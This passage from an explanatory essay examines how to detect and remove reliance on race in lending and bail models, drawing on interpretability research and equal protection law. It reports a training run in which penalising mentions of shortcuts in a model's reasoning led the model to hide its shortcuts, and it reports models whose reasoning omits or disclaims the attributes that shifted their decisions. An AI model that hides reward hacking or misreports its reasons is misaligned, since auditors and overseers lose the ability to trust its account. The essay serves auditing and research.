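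Rosen and Culotta built the model for people who monitor courts, and they warn against using it to decide cases. If a court did use a model like this to set bail, it would matter more that the predictions changed with race at all than how law and demographics compared, since race would not have to be the main factor to trigger strict scrutiny.

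## Can reliance be read from a network's internals or its written reasoning?

A paired-input test compares a model's inputs with its outputs. An analyst can also inspect a neural network's internal states, and a language model can write out its reasoning before it answers. Suppose the lender gives its application files to a language model. If an analyst could find membership of G in the model's internal states, or read in its reasoning that it had marked someone down for living in North, the lender might not need thousands of paired tests.

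### What a probe can find

Each layer of a neural network produces a long list of numbers, called the internal state, which the next layer takes as its input. A probe is a small classifier that an analyst trains on these lists to predict some property of the input. A typical probe computes

P(member of G) = σ(w·h + b)

where h is the internal state, w and b are numbers fitted from labelled examples, and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. If the probe predicts membership well for new applicants, the network encodes it.

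We need a benchmark to judge whether a probe predicts well. Suppose the state contains the postal area and nothing else related to G. The best probe gives applicants from North a 50% chance of belonging to G and those from South a 7% chance. If it must classify each applicant as in or out of G, it is right 80% of the time, the same as answering "not in G" for everyone. Yet the state does carry information about G, since a random member gets a higher score than a random non-member 78% of the time, counting ties as half. An accuracy figure can therefore hide an encoded attribute, or make one seem present if the reader forgets that 80% of applicants are outside G.

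Even a very accurate probe doesn't show that the network relies on a feature, because the analyst chose w and the network doesn't have to perform the same calculation. For example, a probe for the postal area would succeed on the lender's network that copies the postal area into an unused value.

A failed probe also doesn't show that the information is missing. Membership of G might depend on whether two internal values differ, which a probe that only adds up weighted values can't detect.

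### Changing the internal state

To test reliance, an analyst has to change the state h and see whether the output changes. Ablation removes part of the state. If u is a unit vector that encodes the attribute, the analyst replaces h with h − (u·h)u, or sets the component along u to its average. Steering adds a multiple of a direction v, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength.

Suppose a tiny network stores each applicant's postal area twice (1 for North, 0 for South) and refuses anyone whose first copy exceeds 0.5. A probe can read the area equally well from either copy. But setting the first copy to zero gets everyone approved, while setting the second to zero changes no decisions, so the network relies only on the first.

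Ablation can miss reliance if the network stores a second copy of the feature. If it refuses applicants when either copy exceeds 0.5, removing one copy changes nothing because the other still triggers the refusal. The result can also depend on the replacement value. If the network used only one copy, with a cut-off of 0.25, it would approve everyone when that copy was replaced with zero but refuse everyone when it was replaced with its average of 0.3. Either result would show reliance, but neither would show how the network treats real applicants.

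An analyst using steering can also push a network's internal state far beyond anything a real application would produce. The analyst then learns what the network could do under those conditions, which may differ from what it does in practice.

### A search for race in two small models

Nguyen and Tan (2025), in *On the Effectiveness and Generalization of Race Representations for Debiasing High-Stakes Decisions*, avoided extreme values by copying part of the model's internal state from one applicant's run into another's. They tested two small language models, Gemma 2B Instruct and LLaMA 3.2 3B Instruct, on made-up applications to 20 universities and for 40 jobs. Each application listed a few qualifications, such as grades and recommendation letters, and a name that suggested the applicant's race, and the model answered yes or no.

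In one test, Gemma admitted 62% of applicants with white names and about 50% of those with Black names. The name affected more individual decisions than this gap suggests. The researchers gave each applicant profile four names, each from a different racial group, and scored the variation among the four answers from 0 to 50. Gemma's average score in admissions was 13.5, which implies that the name changed the answer for between 27% and 31% of profiles.

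The researchers then searched for the part of the state responsible. If that part encodes race, copying it from applicant A's run into applicant B's should give B the decision that B would have received under A's name. They used training to adjust which part to copy until the decisions after copying matched the decisions after a name change as often as possible. The best part for Gemma, which they call a race subspace, took up 500 of the state's 2,048 dimensions. On new applicants, copying this part matched the effect of a name change 85% of the time in admissions and 84% in hiring, compared with about half by chance. LLaMA's best result was 72%.

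This is stronger evidence than a probe could give, because copying the values changed decisions. But the search favors any subspace that reproduces the effect of a new name. Names also suggest gender and perhaps social class, so saying that the subspace encodes race is partly an interpretation.

In an ablation, Nguyen and Tan replaced each applicant's values in the subspace with the average across races. They also tried the admissions subspace in three other settings.

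| Setting | Variation between names, before and after | Average acceptance rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Admissions, original prompt | 13.5 → 5.8 | 55% → 60% |
| Hiring | 7.3 → 2.7 | 66% → 70% |
| Admissions, profile as a bulleted list | 9.5 → 3.1 | 41% → 4% |
| Admissions, race stated in the prompt | 22.3 → 4.8 | 54% → 74% |

The subspace transferred well to hiring, but when the researchers merely reformatted the profile as a list, the variation fell only because the model rejected almost everyone. When the prompt stated race outright, Gemma admitted 57% of Black applicants and 19% of white ones, the opposite of its preference with names. Averaging the subspace reduced that disparity, but averaging the whole state reduced it almost as much, so the subspace may have had no special role.

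Their controls also show why a changed output isn't always evidence of reliance. When they deleted 500 dimensions at random, Gemma rejected everyone. When they deleted the race subspace, Gemma still made sensible admissions decisions but rejected every job applicant, so the deletion may simply have damaged its ability to judge job applicants.

These models are very small by current standards. Larger ones may represent race more consistently, but an auditor couldn't assume so. An auditor who found a subspace with one version of the lender's prompt would need to test it again after every change to the application form.

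### Splitting a state into parts

With a probe, the analyst has to decide in advance what to look for. A sparse autoencoder is meant to list what a state contains without that guidance. It is a second network that rewrites each state as a sum of a few directions from a large stock:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Training makes the sum as close to h as possible while keeping almost all of the amounts f at zero. Researchers then name a component after reading the texts that make its amount large. They call these components features, although each is a part of the network's state and not a fact about an applicant.

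In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) used sparse autoencoders to test whether recognising a person's race and stereotyping by race depend on the same components. They gave Gemma-2-9B lists of eight names or occupations and told it to label each one by race. It labelled 94.9% of names correctly. Occupations have no correct label, so the researchers measured bias as the distance between the model's labels and an even split across four races.

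They then removed up to 100 components per layer by setting their amounts to zero, and compared ways of choosing which to remove. One method used attribution scores to find components that influenced the answer when labelling names. Removing these reduced racial bias about occupations by 34.2% and lowered accuracy on names by only 2.1%. Another method picked components whose amounts correlated with the racial labels given to occupations. Removing these lowered accuracy on names by 14.5% and barely reduced the bias. A component can therefore correlate closely with race without producing the stereotype, which is the same difficulty that probes have.

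The first result suggests that a model can recognise race without stereotyping by it, at least in part. An even split is a crude standard, though, because making the model's labels more random would also move them towards it. The accuracy on names makes added randomness a less likely explanation, but doesn't rule it out for occupations. The average also combines shifts in both directions, since bias fell for engineers and sheriffs but rose for janitors and carpenters.

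The same technique failed for education. Shan and Mueller asked the model which qualification each occupation requires and compared its answers with official American statistics. Removing the components with the highest attribution scores increased the error by 75.5%, because the model began to answer "Bachelor's degree" for jobs of all kinds. Removing the correlated components reduced the error by about 31%. Without the statistics, an analyst could not have known which method to trust.

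Component names would not have helped much either, because the influential components responded to formal phrasing, technical terms and academic language, not to explicit references to race. An auditor who searched the names for "race" would have missed them. *AxBench*, a 2025 benchmark that Nguyen and Tan cite, gives another reason for caution. It found that instructing a model controlled its behaviour better than steering its internal states, and according to its subtitle, even simple baselines outperform sparse autoencoders. But that comparison concerns control, and a tool that controls a model poorly can still be useful for finding out what the model encodes.

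### Equal decisions with different internal states

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals*, Tripathy and Buckmann (2026) of the Bank of England studied a model whose answers were not biased, unlike those in the experiments described so far. They wrote 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications. The applications in each pair had the same credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county, but one had a typically Black name and the other a typically white one. Gemma-3-12B-IT, a language model with 48 layers, approved 27.27% of the white-name applications and 27.13% of the Black-name ones. Only 22 pairs received different answers, 12 favouring the white name and 10 the Black name.

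The internal states still differed. For each layer, Tripathy and Buckmann subtracted the state for the white name from the state for the Black name and averaged the differences over all pairs. The length of this average difference grew from almost zero in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last, then dropped to about 8 in the last. Even at its peak, it was only about 1% of the size of the states.

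They then used the average difference to steer the model. Among 100 new pairs, the model had approved 32 applicants with white names. Adding 40 times the difference at one of layers 18 to 24 turned nearly all of these approvals into refusals. Steering in the opposite direction had little effect on approvals of applicants with Black names, and neither direction turned many refusals into approvals.

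This is weaker evidence about real decisions than it looks. Multiplying a 1% difference by forty produces a change equal to about 40% of the state, which is larger than any change of name produces. Even the smallest push was five times the natural difference. In the 1,500 pairs, which tested the natural difference, it had almost no effect.

The direction of the effect is also hard to interpret. In every test, the researchers steered applicants towards the other group, so we can't tell whether the result depended on the applicant's original group or only on the direction of steering. In a second model, Qwen2.5-14B, the pattern reversed, and steering worked best on applicants with Black names. If both models had absorbed the same social prejudice, we would expect them to agree. In a third model, Llama-3.1-8B, steering mostly made the output incoherent.

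Tripathy and Buckmann repeated the test with pairs of names from the same racial group. The differences were much smaller and changed far fewer approvals, which suggests that the original difference isn't just a reaction to unfamiliar words. Size alone may explain some of the drop in changed approvals, because multiplying a smaller difference by 40 produces a weaker intervention.

A sparse autoencoder with about 16,000 components found no component that appeared to represent race in any of the four layers examined. The information may be spread across many components, or the autoencoder may have been too small to isolate it. An auditor who relied on this tool would have reported no trace of race, even though the model's states differed by race throughout. Failing to find an attribute with a sparse autoencoder is therefore poor evidence that a model doesn't encode it.

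### Does a suppressed attribute count as used?

If relying on a feature means that the feature changes the output, Gemma 3 relied very little on names in these applications, and the small effect favoured neither race. This definition seems right for a claim of disparate treatment. A loan officer may notice an applicant's race and even hold a prejudice, but has not treated the applicant worse if anyone else would have got the same decision.

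The definition in *Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* could give a different answer, because it also covers a program's intermediate values, even if later steps cancel them. In Gemma 3, later layers might cancel an effect that the middle layers produce. Testing this would require changing the middle layers' activations by the amount that a new name changes them, then checking whether the model's decisions change.

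Tripathy and Buckmann propose that regulators could require sellers of AI systems to show that injecting such differences doesn't systematically alter outcomes. A model could fail this test without ever treating two real applicants differently. It would therefore be more reasonable to treat a failure as a sign that the model's even-handedness may be fragile, and as a reason to test it under more conditions. Gemma 2B's behaviour supports that caution, since stating race in the prompt reversed its preference.

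Suppressing an attribute can also distort the output. *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) used pictures of workers whose gender was unclear to test models that answer questions about images. The models' internal states associated florists, nurses and preschool teachers with women, yet when forced to choose a gender, some or most of the models answered "male". No model answered "female" when its internal states associated the job with men. The models appear to default to "male" and to filter out only the internal signal that conflicts with that default.

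Whether an encoded attribute matters also depends on which part of the model a company uses. Some image-search and sorting systems use a network's internal states directly instead of its final output. If the lender fed the internal states from Gemma 3's middle layers into its own scoring model, the last layer would no longer cancel the difference between names. The scoring model could then learn to rely on that difference, and the 1,500 equal decisions would not be evidence about the new system.

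### What models leave out of their reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. If this text listed everything that influenced the decision, a lender could search it for mentions of race or neighbourhood.

Early tests checked whether a model's answers contradicted each other. For example, a model might produce an argument that one river is longer than another, then argue the reverse when someone swapped the names in the question. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild* (2025) found that the rate of such after-the-fact justification ranged from 13% for GPT-4o-mini to 0.04% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 with extended reasoning. On this measure, the problem had nearly disappeared in the best models of early 2025.

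But a decision can be coherent and still depend on something the model doesn't mention. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automatically searched for such cases in hiring, loan and university admissions decisions made by seven models from 2025. One language model read a sample of applications and suggested attributes that might matter. Another wrote two versions of each application, one emphasising the attribute and one removing it. The researchers then compared the decisions on the two versions and, where they differed, checked whether the reasoning mentioned the attribute. They counted an attribute as an unmentioned bias if it significantly shifted decisions and the model cited it in no more than 30% of the cases where the decisions differed.

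These are the results for loans, based on up to 2,500 applications per attribute.

| Change in the application | Models with an unmentioned effect | Increase in approvals, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Female applicant instead of male | 5 of 7 | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Better English | 3 of 7 | 2.1 to 4.8 |
| More formal tone | 2 of 7 | 3.3 to 4.4 |
| Minority ethnicity | 2 of 7 | 2.0 to 6.0 |
| Minority religion | 1 of 7 | 3.7 |

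The religion result came from Claude Sonnet 4. One pair of loan applications differed only in a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude refused one, saying the debt-to-income ratio was too high, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It didn't mention religion in either explanation. Each explanation looks like an ordinary financial judgement on its own, and the omission is visible only when the two are compared, so checking the reasoning still requires a paired-input test.

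Every gender effect that Arcuschin and colleagues reported favoured women, and every effect of race or ethnicity favoured minorities, which fits several of the name-swap experiments on hiring. They use "bias" to mean any systematic shift and leave it to others to decide which shifts are wrong. Good English might matter legitimately for some jobs, but it is harder to justify as a factor in a loan decision, and it could stand in for national origin.

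The search is reasonably reliable. The researchers tested it by instructing Gemma 3 27B to favour particular attributes, either secretly or openly. It detected 34 of the 40 secret biases and correctly set aside all 40 open ones. But it can only find attributes that the first language model suggests, and it would miss small effects. It also doesn't recognise indirect mentions. If a model's reasoning cited an applicant's "settled neighbourhood" as a strength, the search would not count this as a mention of race, even if race had entered the decision that way.

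Training a model to reason at length did not reduce the number of biases it left unmentioned. In loan decisions, the researchers found as many unmentioned biases in QwQ-32B, which had this training, as in a sibling model that did not.

### Mentions and disclaimers

A model's written reasoning can also mention an attribute that had no effect, or mention one only to deny its influence. Grok 4.1 Fast's responses named demographic details far more often than those of the other models. One race-related attribute appeared in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. In loan decisions, its responses tended to dismiss such details as "noted but irrelevant to financial underwriting". The search counted a dismissal as a mention, so an attribute could shift Grok's decisions and still be left off the list of unmentioned biases. This would mislead a lender more than an unmentioned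 bias would, because the written record would contain an explicit denial.

Disclaimers are also common when a language model explains another model's decision. In *Fairness in Explainable AI Narratives*, Van den Bulck, Goethals and Martens (2026) trained random forests, which are scoring models that combine many decision trees, on data about credit, employment, school pupils and law students. These models did not receive the protected attributes. Five language models wrote short explanations for 100 people per data set who got an unfavourable result, based on each person's profile and the three features with the largest SHAP scores. The prompts stated that the scoring model had not used the protected attributes.

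Outside the data on school pupils, 45 of the 46 mentions of protected attributes were disclaimers, such as a statement that gender and race had played no role. These were accurate only in that the scoring model never received those columns. They couldn't show whether the scoring model relied on proxies, because the language models had no information about that. An applicant who read one would probably take it as a broader assurance.

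The disclaimers themselves depended on race. In the law school data, Claude Sonnet 4.6 added them to 38% of explanations for non-white applicants and 12% for white ones. When Van den Bulck and colleagues relabelled the non-white applicants as white and changed nothing else, the rate fell to 10%. The disclaimers also displaced information useful to applicants, because explanations were limited to 250 words. Explanations with a disclaimer covered 10.7% of the less important features, compared with 23.6% for those without.

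In the school data, GPT-4o-mini made the opposite error by citing health, which the scoring model had never received. It mentioned health in 27.9% of explanations for pupils in poor health and 1.8% for the others, and nearly half of these mentions presented health as a cause of the result. The smaller language models also tended to invent plausible reasons. When a feature had counted in a person's favour, they presented it as a reason for the refusal 51% to 59% of the time, compared with 3% for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

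These texts explain a separate model, so they don't show whether a language model reports its own reasons honestly. They do show that counting mentions would mislead an auditor in either direction. The pupils' explanations mention an attribute that the scoring model could not have used, and the law school explanations deny an influence that nobody had tested for beyond checking the list of inputs.

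### Penalising the mention of a forbidden feature

A developer who found mentions of race in a loan model's reasoning might want to train the model to stop, most obviously by penalising it whenever race appears. An accident at Google suggests what could happen as a result.

Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. A shortcut is a way of scoring well on a task without properly doing it. During training, terms related to shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, while signs of shortcuts in the solutions became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. These figures come from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent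 Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026).

These percentages understate the change. If the model took 100 shortcuts at the start and that number grew in line with the signs, to 126, the shortcuts it didn't mention would have risen from about 11 to 46, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 89 to 80. The penalty made shortcuts much harder to find by reading the model's reasoning, without reducing their number.

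Google also looked at a comparable run in which the penalty could no longer depend on the reasoning. Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in that run, which supports the view that the penalty caused the model to stop mentioning them in the affected run. The evidence is limited because the affected run was small and was not part of any released model. It also concerned shortcuts, not protected attributes, so we have to infer that a penalty on mentioning race would work the same way.

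The inference is plausible because the incentive is the same. Suppose the lender's model refuses an applicant partly because of a neighbourhood, and its written reasoning includes a sentence stating this. If training penalises that sentence, the model can avoid the penalty by changing the decision or by leaving the sentence out. Leaving it out is usually easier, since the neighbourhood may still help predict repayment, and the rest of the training rewards accurate prediction.

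Training a model to avoid sensitive concepts may also make it worse at detecting bias, including its own failure to recognise when race is at issue. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) draws this conclusion from a study of the words "black" and "white", which can refer to races or to colours.

A lender that wants the model's written reasoning to stay useful as evidence should therefore avoid penalising what it contains. An auditor can use a remark like Grok's "noted but irrelevant" to decide which paired-input test to run next, although the remark doesn't prove that race affected a loan decision. A penalty would probably remove the remark, and the auditor would have to think of the test without it.

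## Can forbidden reliance be removed, and is removing it lawful?

Suppose the lender's tests show that its model relies on the postal area, and the lender decides to end that reliance. It could drop the area as an input, refit the model so that the area no longer acts as a proxy for membership of G, alter the area's values before the model receives them, or edit the model's internal states. Each repair removes something different, and some require data on who belongs to G.

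### Dropping the feature

Deleting the area removes all the information it contributed, including any unrelated to G. If the area is the lender's only feature, the model then gives every applicant the same prediction. With a cut-off of 87.5% it approves everyone, because 88% of all applicants repay in case 1 (where repayment depends on the group) and 88.5% in case 2 (where it depends on the area). Of the 300 applicants from North, 255 repay and 45 default, and those defaults cost as much as 315 lost customers. Approving North therefore leaves the lender worse off than refusing it, by the equivalent of 60 lost customers. The loss is the same in both cases, although only in case 1 did the area predict repayment by revealing G.

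A real lender has other features, and they take over part of the deleted feature's work. Yang and Dobbie (2020), in *Equal Protection Under Algorithms*, use a standard formula from statistics to show how this happens when a builder leaves out race:

Weight on an input without race = weight with race + (effect of race × how closely the input tracks race)

In case 1, members of G repay 10 points less often than their neighbours, and G's share of applicants is 43 percentage points higher in North than in South. A model that doesn't receive G therefore gives the area a weight of 0 + 10 × 0.43 = 4.3 points.

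Yang and Dobbie predicted which of 264,379 Black and white men released before trial in New York City would miss a court date. They used 11 inputs, such as age, charges and past convictions. Every input was correlated with race, so removing all the correlated inputs would have left none. When the model included race, a drink-driving charge lowered the predicted risk by 6.4 points. When they dropped race, the same charge lowered it by 7.2 points, because it had become partly a sign that the defendant was white.

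### Fitting with race, predicting without it

Yang and Dobbie's main repair keeps all the inputs but uses each person's race only to fit the model. Including race at that stage keeps the other inputs from absorbing its effect. When the model makes predictions, everyone gets the same value for race, the population average.

In the lender's case 1, the first step gives membership of G a weight of −10 points and the area a weight of zero. The second step sets membership of G to 0.2 for every applicant, so everyone's predicted chance of repaying is 90 − 10 × 0.2 = 88%. In case 2, G has no weight and the area keeps its 5 points. The repaired model approves everyone in case 1 but still refuses everyone from North in case 2, including 75% of G. The lender loses 60 customers in case 1 and none in case 2. Unlike deletion, the repair removes only the part of the area's predictive value that comes from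 revealing membership of G, which Prince and Schwarcz call proxy discrimination.

Yang and Dobbie then simulated a policy of releasing the half of the New York defendants with the lowest predicted risk.

| Model | Black share of those released | Share of those released who miss court |
|---|---|---|
| Uses race | 63.6% | 8.35% |
| Drops race | 69.5% | 8.38% |
| Uses race only for fitting | 70.4% | 8.40% |

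The repair barely reduces accuracy. Yang and Dobbie roughly calculate that applying it across the city would have released about 3,500 more Black defendants over five years than dropping race would have, with 76 more missed appearances. But dropping race had already raised the Black share by 5.9 points, and the repair added only 0.9. If the courts released 90% of defendants, it would add 0.05 points. These results don't support their description of the proxy effects as substantial, at least for a simple model with 11 inputs. The repair might matter more for a model with hundreds of inputs, which could reconstruct race more accurately.

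The method corrects the weights but not the inputs. If police arrested Black men more readily, their longer records would still count against them. Yang and Dobbie acknowledge this and offer a second version that learns its weights from white defendants alone and applies them to everyone. They suggest it for cases where white defendants' records are more reliable. Its results were similar, with a Black share of 70.3% and 8.42% missing court.

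A single set of weights can also be wrong for one of the groups. Ho and Xiang (2020), in *Affirmative Algorithms*, imagine a company that predicts job performance from the number of optional computer science courses an applicant took. If minority students avoided those courses because they felt unwelcome, the number would be a poor measure of their ability. A model that ignored group membership when predicting would then reject strong minority candidates. Letting it use membership could make it more accurate and, by many definitions, fairer, but the law restricts this use of race more clearly than any other.

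The lender can check the repair by comparing the weight the area gets when G is in the model and when it is not, but it needs better data on who belongs to G than estimates based partly on addresses.

### Adjusting a revealing feature

Sharma proposes altering a feature that fails the screening test instead of deleting it. A second model uses the features that passed to calculate a correction for each applicant, and the lender adds the correction to the original value. Training rewards corrections that are small and that lower the group's share in the feature's most revealing region. The second model needs group membership only during training.

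Sharma tried this on the Californian census records, in which a low level of education counted as a proxy for the group "some other race". A classifier predicting who earned more than $50,000 scored a random high earner above a random low earner 89.6% of the time with education included, and 88.7% without it. One version of the adjustment lowered the group's share in the most revealing region from 29% to 16%, while keeping 77% of the accuracy that education had added. The group makes up about 12% of the whole population. Random noise strong enough to lower the share only to 19.5% removed all of the added accuracy.

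In artificial data, every flagged feature passed after adjustment. When the feature was a strong predictor, it kept between 68% and 90% of its value.

These results look better than they are, because the scoring model also receives the features used to calculate the correction. Suppose an applicant's original value is 12 and the correction is −3. The scoring model receives 9, but it can calculate the −3 from the other features and recover the 12. Its combined inputs therefore reveal exactly as much about group membership as before. Sharma's check can't detect this because it tests one feature at a time. A stricter test would be to train a classifier to predict membership from the whole adjusted set of features.

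### Editing internal states

A lender that uses a language model has no table of weights to correct. It can instruct the model to ignore race, but Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, found that such instructions fail under realistic conditions. They gave models real résumés with names that signalled different races and genders, along with one of four warnings against discrimination. Without details about the company, the gaps in interview rates were close to zero. When the researchers added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its public careers page, gaps of up to 12 percentage points appeared, always in favour of Black and female candidates.

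Small changes to the task could remove these gaps or bring them back. With details about Meta in the prompt, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash favoured Black candidates by 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Asking for reasoning first removed the gap, but an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Deleting the phrases about diversity from Meta's description made little difference. An employer who had tested only the bare prompt would have concluded that the warnings worked.

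Karvonen and Marks then edited four models whose internal states they could access. They used an artificial data set to find the average difference between the states for Black and white people, and did the same for men and women. For each of these two directions, they replaced the state h with

h′ = h − (u·h − b)u

where u is the direction and b is the midpoint between the two groups. The edit moves everyone to that midpoint, at every layer and for every piece of text the model reads. Simply setting the component to zero had left the Gemma 3 models unable to give valid answers.

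After the edit, the gaps were usually below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced gaps when the résumés had no names but mentioned a historically Black college, such as Morehouse, or a mostly white one, such as Emory. This is encouraging because these directions carried over from artificial examples to real résumés, whereas Nguyen and Tan's race subspace had failed when they merely reformatted the applications. The edit lowered scores on a general knowledge test by 0.1 points for Mistral Small 24B and 3.7 points for Gemma 3 12B.

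The reported gaps are averages, so they don't rule out names still changing individual decisions in both directions. The researchers also covered only two races and two genders, and a lender that rents a model without access to its internal states couldn't use the method. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) cautions that removing a concept this way does not guarantee fairness, since an attribute can be entangled with information the task needs, and incomplete removal can give false reassurance. How much to remove is also a matter of judgement. In *Debiasing Without Protected Attributes* (2026), a method that finds what to erase without attribute labels reduced disparities most when it removed 50 directions, but removing 24 often gave a better balance between reducing disparities and preserving accuracy.

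### Letting a person choose what to remove

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) describes a repair that doesn't require naming the forbidden attribute in advance. The researchers trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so the classifier could succeed by learning gender alone. The researchers used sparse autoencoders to identify 67 internal components that influenced its answers. They then examined the texts that activated each component and removed the 55 components they judged irrelevant to profession.

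The table gives results on a test set with equal numbers of men and women in each profession. The second column is how often the classifier's answer matched the person's gender, where 50% is chance. The third is the lowest accuracy for any of the four groups, such as male nurses.

| Classifier | Profession correct | Answer matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
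| 55 components removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| Removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on balanced data instead | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The repair made the classifier much more accurate, but only because gender had no predictive value in the test set. If a forbidden attribute does predict the outcome, as membership of G does in case 1, removing it will usually reduce accuracy. The experiment also used a very small language model, Pythia-70M, and required only an easy judgement, since most people would agree that words associated with women are irrelevant to whether someone is a nurse. A reviewer would find it harder to decide whether a component that responds to insecure jobs in North is relevant to repayment. The influential components in Shan and Mueller's work had no obvious connection to race, so a reviewer might have kept them.

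### Is the repair a racial classification?

None of these repairs gives the finished model an applicant's recorded race or sex, but they differ in how much they depend on such data beforehand.

| Repair | Group data needed to build it | Group data needed to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the feature | None | Applicants' groups, to see whether other features replace it |
| Yang and Dobbie | Past borrowers' groups | The same |
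| Sharma | Past applicants' groups | Groups of applicants not used in training |
| Karvonen and Marks | Artificial examples labelled by race and gender | Résumés with altered names or colleges |
| *Sparse Feature Circuits* | None | Biographies labelled by gender |

Using this data could itself create a constitutional problem for a state agency. Ho and Xiang argue that courts would probably treat most technical methods for making models fairer as a form of affirmative action. In Gratz v. Bollinger (2003), the Supreme Court struck down a University of Michigan admissions system that gave applicants from under-represented minorities 20 points on a 150-point scale. A lender that sets a lower cut-off score for one group does much the same thing. Good intentions don't avoid the problem, because in Parents Involved in Community Schools v. Seattle School District No. 1 (2007), the Court ruled against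 a school district that had used race as a tiebreaker to integrate its schools.

The argument is weaker against methods that use race only in training, which Ho and Xiang accept look more neutral. They respond that such methods can have the same effect as treating groups differently and can reduce accuracy unnecessarily, so the methods might not be narrowly tailored. But a court would consider tailoring only after deciding that strict scrutiny applied, and whether it applies is the point in dispute.

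Yang and Dobbie reply that their method treats nobody differently because of race, since two defendants who differ only in race get the same prediction. They argue that fitting the model is like collecting census data, which courts don't treat as a suspect classification. They also cite voting cases in which a legislature's awareness of race did not by itself trigger strict scrutiny. The voting cases are less helpful, because courts apply strict scrutiny less readily to voting districts than to most other decisions.

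*Race-Aware Algorithms*, a law review article written partly in answer to Ho and Xiang, argues that, contrary to their approach, a court should first ask whether a repair discriminates at all, and only then whether affirmative action law can justify it. The article considers it lawful to discard supervisors' ratings that underrate Black employees, or to choose a less biased target, as Obermeyer and colleagues did for hospital patients. It expects courts to reject methods that adjust scores to give each group a fixed share of approvals. It places repairs that use race only in training between these two groups. Such repairs are easier to defend if the builder can give a reason for each change, such as unreliable data, and harder if software removes features until the groups' results match.

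The article adds that there is no single correct model for a repair to depart from, so a rejected white applicant has no settled right to the unrepaired version. That might not satisfy the applicant. Suppose the state agency can make only 700 loans. In case 1, its original model gives them all to applicants from South. The repaired model rates everyone at 88%, so the agency holds a lottery in which each applicant has a 70% chance. The expected number of loans to G rises from 50 to 140, and the number to everyone else falls from 650 to 560. An applicant from South who is outside G and loses the lottery can truthfully say that they would have received a loan if the agency had not used group data. The agency can truthfully reply that members of G who live in South faced the same lottery.

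Under Feeney, the agency's purpose would matter. If the agency repaired the model to stop it from predicting repayment from group membership, it has a good argument that the larger number of loans to G was only a consequence. If the agency chose the repair to increase that number, it acted "because of" the effect, and strict scrutiny would probably apply.

### After Students for Fair Admissions

Students for Fair Admissions (2023) made it harder to defend a repair by citing the value of diversity. Ho and Xiang had already recommended relying instead on government contracting cases, which allow explicit racial remedies if the government has strong evidence of its own role in past discrimination and the remedy is proportionate to that role. The 2023 decision left room for such remedies. An agency might therefore be able to justify a repair if it had once refused loans in North because members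 of G lived there, but probably not if it had only found a gap between the groups.

The decision also left uncertain how far people may use neutral methods to pursue a racial aim. *Diversity by Facially Neutral Means* opens with an oral argument exchange in which Justice Kagan said that a proxy designed to achieve the same results as a forbidden classification can also violate the Constitution. The challengers' lawyer agreed. If courts apply that principle to repairs, withholding race from the finished model won't be enough to protect a builder who wanted a particular racial result.

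The federal government went further in April 2026, when the Justice Department (2026) joined a lawsuit by the AI company xAI against a Colorado law on algorithmic discrimination. It argued that the law violates equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, and by exempting some discrimination intended to increase diversity. This argument applies more closely to methods that aim to equalise results than to Yang and Dobbie's, which can leave a large gap between groups. It is also only a litigant's position, and the court may never rule on it. According to AI Law Wiki's *News DOJ Complaint xAI Colorado May 2026* (2026), the court paused enforcement of the law, and a Colorado bill would remove the requirement to audit for bias and delay the law until January 2027.

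A private lender faces different obstacles. Regulation B bans using race as a variable, but it isn't clear whether the ban applies when the builder fits a model with race and then replaces race with a constant. The lender also has less reason to take the risk now that the CFPB no longer recognises disparate-impact claims under ECOA. In Ricci v. DeStefano (2009), an employment case, New Haven discarded the results of a promotion exam because no Black firefighters would have been promoted. The Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, and that the city needed strong evidence that it would otherwise have been liable for disparate impact. If courts applied the same rule to lending, a lender that faced no disparate-impact liability could not justify using race as a way to avoid it.

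No court has decided whether fitting a model with race and then withholding race from its predictions is a racial classification. *Race-Aware Algorithms* found no case law on the point, and Sharma still described the legality of such methods as unsettled in 2026. The law is also unsettled on edits to a model's internal states, which make it harder to argue that nobody is treated differently when the decision is made. Karvonen and Marks's method measures where the model's internal state for each applicant lies between the Black and white averages, then moves it to the midpoint, so the states for typical Black and white applicants move in opposite directions. A challenger could call this a racial adjustment to every application, even if an engineer would describe it as removing race from the decision.

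## Would this evidence satisfy a court or a regulator?

An applicant who sues the lender has to prove particular facts, which vary with the claim. Evidence about a model helps only if it is relevant to one of them.

| What a party may have to show | Evidence that bears on it | What that evidence can't show |
|---|---|---|
| The model used the protected attribute | The list of inputs, the code, and paired-input tests that change only the attribute | Whether permitted features stand in for the attribute |
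| Someone chose a proxy on purpose | Emails, design notes, testimony, and a list of the features the builders rejected | How much the proxy changed the decisions |
| The feature serves a legitimate aim | Repayment records for each area, compared within each group | Whether default was the right outcome to predict |
| One group fared worse | Refusal rates for each group | What caused the difference |
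| A less harmful alternative exists | Other models, trained and tested on the same records | That no better model exists, if the search finds none |

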